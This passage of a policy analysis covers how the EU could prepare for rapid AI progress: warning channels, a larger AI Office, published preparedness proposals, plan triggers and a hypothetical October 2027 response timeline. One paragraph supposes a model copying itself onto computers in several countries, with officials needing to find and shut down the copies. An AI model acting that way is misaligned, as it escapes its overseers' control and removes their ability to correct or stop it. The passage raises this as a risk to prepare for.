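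European evaluators can also learn from other governments through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea among its members. France also takes part, but Germany did not in late 2025, and China is not a member. The network develops common methods and documentation standards so that test results mean the same thing in different countries. But it doesn't require a member that finds something dangerous in an unreleased model to tell the others, and the member's agreement with the developer may forbid sharing the finding.

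### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American developer discovers during internal tests that its next model can take over the computers that run a regional power grid. Officials in Washington would probably hear of it first, and perhaps officials in London too if the British institute was testing the model. They could warn other European governments through intelligence channels, but they would decide whom to tell and how much.

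The AI Office might hear from the developer, though possibly not until the model went on sale in Europe. An employee could report a suspected violation through the office's whistleblower tool. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who first met this summer, could also formally alert the office to a systemic risk, but would need some evidence first. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to keep whistleblowers' reports confidential. That protects the source but makes it harder to pass the details to a defence ministry.

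The office would then have to find out whether the warning was true. It could ask the developer for information and hold what the act calls a structured dialogue about the company's tests and safeguards. If that wasn't enough, it could consult the AI Board, on which all 27 governments sit, and then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts from the panel to do so. Those governments would at least learn from the consultation that something was wrong. This would probably take weeks even if the developer cooperated. The office sent its first formal requests 22 days after it got the power to do so, although it had known for two years when that power would begin.

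If the danger was real, the Commission could accept binding promises from the developer, require safeguards, or restrict the model in Europe. But these measures would not protect the grid from someone who had stolen the model or used it from another continent. Grid operators would have to fix or disconnect vulnerable systems, and national governments would have to decide whether to alert the police and armed forces. A country could do this in hours if its ministers believed the warning.

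European procedures vary enormously in speed:

| Procedure | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a serious cyberattack | A power company tells its national authority under EU law | at most 24 hours |
| National order against an AI service | Italy's data protection regulator blocks DeepSeek's app, January 2025 | 2 days after its first questions |
| Emergency EU law without Parliament | Gas-saving targets, summer 2022 | 16 days from proposal to adoption |
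| Full use of the EU's political crisis mechanism | COVID-19, early 2020 | 34 days after it began sharing information |
| Ordinary change to EU law, done quickly | The digital omnibus on AI, 2025–2026 | under 9 months |
| Fine under EU digital law | X, under the Digital Services Act, 2023–2025 | 2 years from the formal opening of the case |

The 2022 gas law shows that the EU can act quickly, even on something far harder than issuing a warning. The Council adopted it under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority, without waiting for Parliament. But Russia had already cut gas deliveries by then, and the cuts were obvious even to non-experts. In January 2020, the EU had information about the new virus, but few governments yet believed that it would shut down their economies.

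A warning about AI would probably look more like the second case. It might be a few test results that most ministers couldn't interpret, from a company that benefits from making its product sound powerful. Many of them would reasonably wait for confirmation, and in most EU countries nobody could provide it. Trusted experts who can say within a day or two whether a result is serious would therefore save more time than a faster voting procedure.

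### A larger AI Office

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the AI Office, which already has the legal power to make developers answer its questions. Its two enforcement units have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The 40 posts planned for 2027 would bring them to about 111 if everyone stayed. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

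Money shouldn't prevent the office from growing from 71 to 160 people. Even at €300,000 each, far more than the office pays now, the extra 89 people would cost about €27 million a year. Over seven years, that is roughly 0.01% of Costa's proposed EU budget. CFG's *AI Preparedness* goes further, recommending that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay, and counts this among Europe's most urgent tasks. Ministers would struggle to defend a salary of €1 million, about twice what von der Leyen earns, but the British institute has shown that a smaller premium and interesting work can attract good people.

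The stronger objections concern the Commission itself. Uuk reports that Voss, an ally of von der Leyen, said this autumn that the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes so fast. New posts would come with the same tests, short contracts and citizenship rules unless the EU changed them. However many people the office hired, it couldn't advise a defence minister on how an army should respond to a new model. The office is still worth enlarging, because nobody else can compel developers to answer.

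### A new European institute

A separate institute could copy more of the British model, with its own pay scales, foreign staff and no power to fine anyone. It could brief national leaders as well as the Commission, and developers might talk to it more openly. CFG's proposed "CERN for AI" could also take on this role.

The main argument against an EU AI institute is that it would take too long to set up. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in July 2021, and the authority began work in Frankfurt in July 2025, after nine cities had competed to host it. An AI institute on the same schedule would open around the end of 2030. Member states would still control national security, so the institute would see secret information only if they chose to share it. It would also need some of the same people the AI Office is struggling to hire.

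The Commission could avoid some of this delay by starting the evaluation body planned for 2027 as a small testing laboratory and expanding it if developers and governments found it useful. The laboratory would be less impressive than a new institute with its own founding law, but it could start testing models three years sooner.

### A group of willing states

A few governments could move faster by pooling their own experts and intelligence. They already have the security powers the EU lacks, they wouldn't need all 27 EU members to agree, and Britain could join them. A joint team with security clearances could test a model in one country and brief several governments the same day. CFG recommends partnerships with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, though mainly to build technology and shape global rules.

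Governments have shown some interest in cooperating this way. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries backed September's Finnish-Norwegian call on frontier AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has since asked for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. But sharing secrets is much harder than signing a call, because governments hold back intelligence that might expose a source and share less as a group gets larger.

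A small group would also leave other European governments uninformed. Power grids and banks cross borders, so a warning that reached France and Germany but not Czechia would protect all three countries less well than one that reached them all. The members could promise to pass on urgent warnings without revealing the source, as they often do with terrorist threats. They would have no legal power over developers, so they would need the AI Office to demand any information a company refused to show them, and rules that let the office share that information with them.

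Which countries join matters more than how many. The Finnish-Norwegian call started without Britain and France, the two European countries known to have institutes for evaluating frontier models. A group with neither country would have few people to do the testing. Limiting membership to those two would exclude Germany, the EU's largest economy, and most of the countries that need the warnings.

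## What a preparedness plan would contain

A preparedness plan sets out in advance who watches for rapid AI progress, who decides that it is happening, and what they do next. Without one, a warning could reach all 27 EU governments in a day and still do little good, because they might then spend months working out who should respond. Researchers have published three substantial proposals for Europe, and the EU has had a general preparedness strategy since March 2025, but together these don't amount to such a plan.

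### The proposed AGI Preparedness Report

In December 2025, Negele and colleagues urged the Commission President to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" on how Europe can benefit economically from AGI and stay sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable, secure and prosperous.

Under one proposal, a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would write a report in about six months and present it to the heads of state and government at a dedicated event. The author would be free to reach unwelcome conclusions and able to pay experts several times normal EU salaries. The model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Leaders found Draghi hard to ignore because he had been Italy's prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. He worked with 11 Commission experts and consulted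 many outside academics.

Negele and colleagues give three reasons to ask for a report even though AGI could be close. First, mistakes would be expensive. Hundreds of billions of euros' worth of data centres could turn out to be the wrong kind if the technology changed, and Europe may get only a few attempts. Second, AGI would affect economic, social, foreign and security policy at once, so the departments responsible need to work from shared assumptions. Third, the right policy can depend on technical details. For example, if developers use more of their compute to run models and less to train them, Europe may need many data centres near its users more than it needs a few giant training sites.

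These are good reasons to study a frontier programme carefully before paying for it, but poor reasons to postpone hiring engineers or fixing hospital computers, which would be useful under almost any assumptions. A six-month report commissioned now would arrive in June 2027, in time to influence the laws governing the EU's next spending programmes but probably not the size of the budget.

### Partial answers so far

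Nobody appears to have commissioned the report, though several groups have since done part of the work. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* took its contributors about four months, which suggests six months is realistic. But no EU institution asked for it, so none has to respond to it.

The Commission has asked for advice on narrower subjects than a preparedness plan. Its Expert Forum looked at how Europe could build frontier AI and how it could "access, choose, control and benefit from" models from any developer, according to the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. Jim Hagemann Snabe's blueprint covers industrial AI. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which the Commission's independent ethics advisers delivered in November, covers safety, security and human agency.

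The unofficial proposals agree on a lot, including Europe's need for more compute and for AI experts in government. But they come from a small, overlapping group of people. Michiel Bakker of MIT co-wrote the RAND Europe report and sat on the strategy's senior council. Philip Fox co-wrote both the strategy and the *Europe 2031* scenario, according to *After Europe 2031* (2026), AIDAQ's notice for a Berlin workshop. The proposals' agreement therefore counts for less than it would if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

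Negele and colleagues also asked for each action to have an owner, a realistic timeline and identified resources. Europe still needs these details, and another general diagnosis would probably add little.

### Twenty options for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took a different approach in *AI Preparedness*. Instead of waiting for one authoritative report, CFG looked for policies that would be worth having however AI develops. It tested them against five scenarios:

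| Scenario | What happens | What Europe would need most |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows as data run short and AI agents stay unreliable | The ability to adopt AI widely and limit its misuse |
| Big AI | Progress continues, but a few companies control the best models | Credible alternatives to those companies |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete over AI and tighten export controls | Money for its own capabilities |
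| Diplomacy | A serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international agreements | Technical expertise to bring to the negotiations |
| Takeoff | AI fully automates AI research, and progress accelerates | Capacity that already exists, since there is no time to build it |

CFG started with more than 40 policies, many inspired by the RAND Europe report. Evaluators judged each policy's urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in the five scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending each one and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept the 20 that did well across the scenarios, and flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious downsides in a particular scenario.

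It wants governments to start with six of them:

- unify EU capital markets, so that investors' money can move easily to AI companies in any member state
- hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay
- set up special zones where data centres get permits quickly
- use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- fund research that makes models harder to misuse, so that developers can publish them more safely
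- invest in basic AI safety science

The other 14 include agencies for high-risk research, a single set of company rules for the whole EU, a high-security data centre, a CERN for AI, and tax reform in case AI replaces many workers.

This method is a sensible way to choose policies when nobody knows how fast AI will advance, but it can exclude measures that would matter enormously in one scenario and little in the others. CFG acknowledges that it favoured robust, feasible policies over those that suit only one scenario. Its list therefore covers building capacity in much more detail than what to do in the first week of a takeoff.

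An "urgent" measure may also take a long time. The EU has been trying to unify its capital markets since 2015, and CFG itself rates the political chances of doing so as low and the difficulty as high. The potential gain is large, because American pension funds invest 1.9% of their assets in venture capital and European ones only 0.018%. But a government that wants results by 2028 should begin with the hiring and the cyber defences.

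### What the Transformative AI Strategy adds

The third part of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* covers three dangers: AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. It recommends that EU institutions and member states build technical expertise, strengthen critical infrastructure and prepare for all three, according to *Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität*, a summary in the German trade magazine *manage it*. A separate volume gives officials details on how to implement the strategy.

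The three dangers need different preparations. Cyber defence mostly requires doing ordinary security work faster. Preparing for an AI-assisted biological attack requires much of what Europe needs for natural outbreaks: early detection, protective equipment, and the ability to develop and produce vaccines quickly. Loss of control is a newer danger, and few officials have ever practised responding to anything like it. If a model began copying itself onto computers in several countries, they would have to find the copies and persuade or order data centres to shut them down.

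The first obstacle may be a lack of political attention. According to medianet, when the strategy came out, Margrethe Vestager, one of its contributors, complained that EU governments either didn't take AI seriously enough or were focused on other priorities.

### Where the proposals leave gaps

The table compares the main parts of a plan with what the three proposals contain. Negele and colleagues mostly list questions for their proposed report, because they didn't want to decide the answers in advance. The last column lists what none of the three appears to settle.

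| Part of the plan | Negele and colleagues | CFG | *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and triggers | Questions, with examples of triggers | AI experts in government | Frontier expertise in EU institutions | Agreed triggers |
| Loss of access | Which uses need European control? | CERN for AI, sovereign data centre | Its main subject | A substitute model, ready to use |
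| Security of data centres and weights | What do high-security uses need? | High-security data centre | European security technology | One standard for all frontier sites in Europe |
| Cyber and biological defence | Are the responsible agencies ready? | Cyber defence, research against misuse | Both | Who pays for small hospitals and towns |
| Loss of control | How can governments decide faster? | Safety science | Preparation for control risks | Who can order a shutdown |
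| Jobs and tax revenue | How to replace lost taxes? | Tax reform | Distribution of gains left out | Money for the first year |
| Defence | What do armed forces need? | No option on military AI | Left out | **Covered by none** |
| Diplomacy | What world order should Europe want? | Partner countries, verification | Alliance of willing member states | A common negotiating position |

Defence is the largest gap and the hardest for a Brussels institution to fill, because the armed forces belong to the member states. A plan could still require every defence ministry to name someone who receives AI warnings and can judge what they mean for air defence, intelligence and nuclear deterrence. It would also have to involve NATO, since most European countries make their war plans through it.

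AI could also cause a very large loss of tax revenue. EU governments get about half of their revenue, roughly €4 trillion a year, from taxes and social contributions on work. If AI shifted 5% of wages into foreign companies' profits that are taxed elsewhere, governments would lose about €200 billion a year, nearly 80% of the annual EU budget under Costa's proposal. They could recover some of this by taxing those companies' European sales. That would probably cause a dispute with Washington, so finance ministries should prepare the tax before they need it.

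### The strategy the EU already has

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), which followed a report by former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö, covers every kind of threat, from floods and pandemics to sabotage and war. It contains 63 actions, including 30 key actions. The first 11 key actions, on foresight and essential services, cover areas such as satellites, medical stockpiles and drinking water, but none is about AI.

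Critics say the strategy lacks focus. It overlaps with EU plans for defence, health and internal security, and countries with little tradition of preparedness may struggle to see what they gain from it. The Commission department in charge has more experience of disaster relief than of strategic projects. Adding a long chapter on AI would make these problems worse.

The strategy's tools could still be useful for AI. The European Commission plans a "crisis dashboard" that combines existing alert systems, and a single assessment of all major risks, which would draw on member states' intelligence. Both are meant to inform the commissioners' meetings on security. The Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which organises European help after disasters, is also supposed to prepare scenarios. The AI Office could add its findings on frontier models to the dashboard and the risk assessment without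 a new law or institution. This would bring AI to the attention of officials who prepare for emergencies, though it wouldn't create a plan.

### Would governments carry out a plan?

Draghi's report is the obvious precedent. After a year, the EU had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11.2%, according to a count cited by Negele and colleagues. At that pace, the EU would finish in 2033, well into the period when AGI could plausibly arrive.

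The count understates progress because it treats a small administrative change and a capital markets union as equal and gives no credit for unfinished work, even though few EU laws pass within a year. Negele and colleagues also argue that Draghi changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness, which the count doesn't include.

But changing the debate doesn't protect anyone during an emergency. If the EU carried out CFG's 20 options at the rate it carried out Draghi's recommendations in their first year, it would complete about two in a year. CFG warns governments not to pick and choose, because the options depend on one another. For instance, a CERN for AI needs data centres to train its models. A few of the options do depend on others in this way, but if the portfolio works only when governments carry out nearly all of it, the EU's record on Draghi's recommendations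 suggests that it won't work.

An emergency plan should therefore be short. Perhaps ten actions would be enough, each with a named official, a deadline and funding. As few as possible should need the agreement of all 27 governments. In 2022, Hungary held up €18 billion of aid for Ukraine, and the EU had to look for other ways to finance it. A single government could block the plan's budget and tax measures in the same way.

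### Choosing the triggers

Governments also need to know when to use the plan. Negele and colleagues suggest several triggers: models that work autonomously on month-long tasks, widespread disruption of jobs, or a credible demonstration that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

The first trigger could go off very soon. If METR's current trend continues, AI will manage month-long software tasks around September 2027, before the EU's next budget begins. But those tasks are tidier than most real work, so the trigger might go off well before AI could do a researcher's job. A trigger based on jobs would go off late, because employment figures take months to arrive and companies may already have reorganised by then.

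Governments could deal with this by setting two trigger levels. The first would be easy to reach and lead only to steps that take little effort, such as briefing ministers, updating the list of organisations that need restricted models, and testing substitutes. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic could have triggered it this autumn. If that estimate turned out to be wrong, Europe would have lost a few weeks of officials' time.

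The second level would release substantial funding and should require stronger evidence, such as confirmation by two evaluators who don't work for the developer. The AI Office's scientific panel could declare the first level, since it can already send formal alerts. National governments should declare the second, because they would have to act on it. The plan should also say when the alert ends. Otherwise governments will keep funding a response to an emergency that never came, or ignore the next warning.

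### A worked example: October 2027

Suppose an American company announces in October 2027 that a new model does most of its AI research. The company will use the model internally and sell weaker versions later. Nobody has attacked Europe, and the announcement breaks no European law.

| Time | Who acts | Authority | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | The AI Office questions the company | The AI Act, though companies dispute how early it applies | None needed |
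| First day | Greece, chairing the Council, starts information-sharing; the Commission President calls a security meeting | The EU's political crisis mechanism; the President's own powers | None needed |
| First day | National cyber agencies alert hospitals, banks and grids | National and EU cybersecurity law | Existing budgets |
| First month | Leaders agree a response; the Commission asks for access for vetted defenders | Consensus among leaders; no power to compel the company | Contracts for access |
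| First month | Governments rent chips for a fallback model | Ordinary procurement | About €260 million a year for 10,000 chips |
| First month | Defence ministers consult in NATO | Article 4 of the NATO treaty | None needed |
| First year | The Council approves emergency loans | Article 122, by qualified majority | Perhaps €150 billion |
| First year | Governments support workers and adapt taxes | National powers; EU tax laws need unanimity | Up to €100 billion in EU loans, on the 2020 precedent |
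| First year | The EU and its partners negotiate over safety and pace | Mandates from the governments | Small |

#### The first day

Officials would first have to find out whether the claim was true, and the AI Office might not get an answer. Euronews reported in July that the Commission expected the riskiest models to be assessed before they reached the European market, but that technology companies disputed whether the rules applied that early. It is even less clear whether the rules apply to a model that the company doesn't intend to sell. The company might still answer, since it presumably sells other models in Europe and wouldn't want a fight with its regulator.

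British officials might know more if their AI Security Institute had tested the model. Someone in the AI Office and in each large national government should therefore know whom to call in London and what they may pass on. If the developer were Chinese, EU and British officials would probably learn little from the company, and Europe would depend more on intelligence services.

Hospitals and power companies shouldn't wait for an answer. National agencies could tell them to install overdue security fixes and check their backups, which would be worth doing even if the announcement turned out to be marketing.

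The EU's solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, wouldn't apply yet, because it obliges member states to help one another after a terrorist attack or a disaster, not after an announcement.

#### The first month

Leaders would need to decide by the end of the month whether to treat the announcement as an emergency. If automated research compressed three years of progress into four months, each month would bring roughly nine months of progress at the earlier pace. Leaders who waited until the next regular summit would be deciding about a different generation of models.

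The Commission could use the access blueprint it is supposed to finish this month to ask the company to include vetted European defenders in any restricted release. It couldn't force the company to agree, because the AI Act's fines and withdrawal orders wouldn't give Europe access to a model the company was withholding.

Governments should also arrange to rent chips in case they lose access to the models they already use. At €3 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about €260 million. That many chips could run about 1,250 copies of a model the size of Mistral's Large 4. However, other buyers would probably want the same chips once the loss of access was announced, so the price could rise sharply. An option to rent the chips, agreed in advance, would therefore be more useful than a budget for renting them.

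If cyberattacks increased, governments could call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private companies that the EU pays to help with serious incidents. It has €36 million for three years, or less than €450,000 per member state per year. That would help with a few serious incidents, but not with attacks across the whole continent.

#### The first year

For larger sums, the best precedent is the EU's defence loan scheme of 2025. The Commission proposed €150 billion in loans that March, and the Council approved them 69 days later under Article 122, the emergency power also used for the 2022 gas law. An announcement in October could lead to borrowing by Christmas, if governments accepted that it justified emergency powers. Parliament challenged the use of Article 122 for the defence loans in court, so lawyers should prepare the legal case for using it for AI in advance.

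The money would be best spent on things that could start working within months, such as cyber defence, access contracts and chips for existing data centres. Borrowing €150 billion wouldn't produce a European frontier model in a year, because Europe would still lack sites, grid connections and experienced researchers.

The EU has a similar precedent for jobs in SURE, a lending scheme it approved in 47 days in 2020. SURE eventually lent 19 countries about €98 billion, mainly to keep workers in their jobs while businesses were closed. The pandemic was temporary, though, and an employer whose work AI has taken over may never need the same staff again. A new scheme should therefore spend more on retraining and income support than on preserving existing jobs. Governments might not need it in the first year, since most companies take longer than that to reorganise.

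Europe would also need a position on whether to slow AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. A spokesman for Germany's digital minister told AFP that halting AI development in Europe was not a viable path, according to medianet. A few days after Amodei's appeal, von der Leyen also called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

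A halt in Europe alone would not affect a model in California, so a plan would need to say whether Europe would support a joint slowdown and help verify that everyone complied. CFG wants Europe to develop tools for this, including ways to track chips and tamper-evident records of data centre activity. Negotiators could use such tools in 2028 only if engineers had already built and tested them.

Governments could rehearse most of the first month in a two-day exercise next spring with the AI Office, a few defence ministries, ENISA and the British institute. The exercise would cost little and would quickly show whether the European participants know whom to contact in London.
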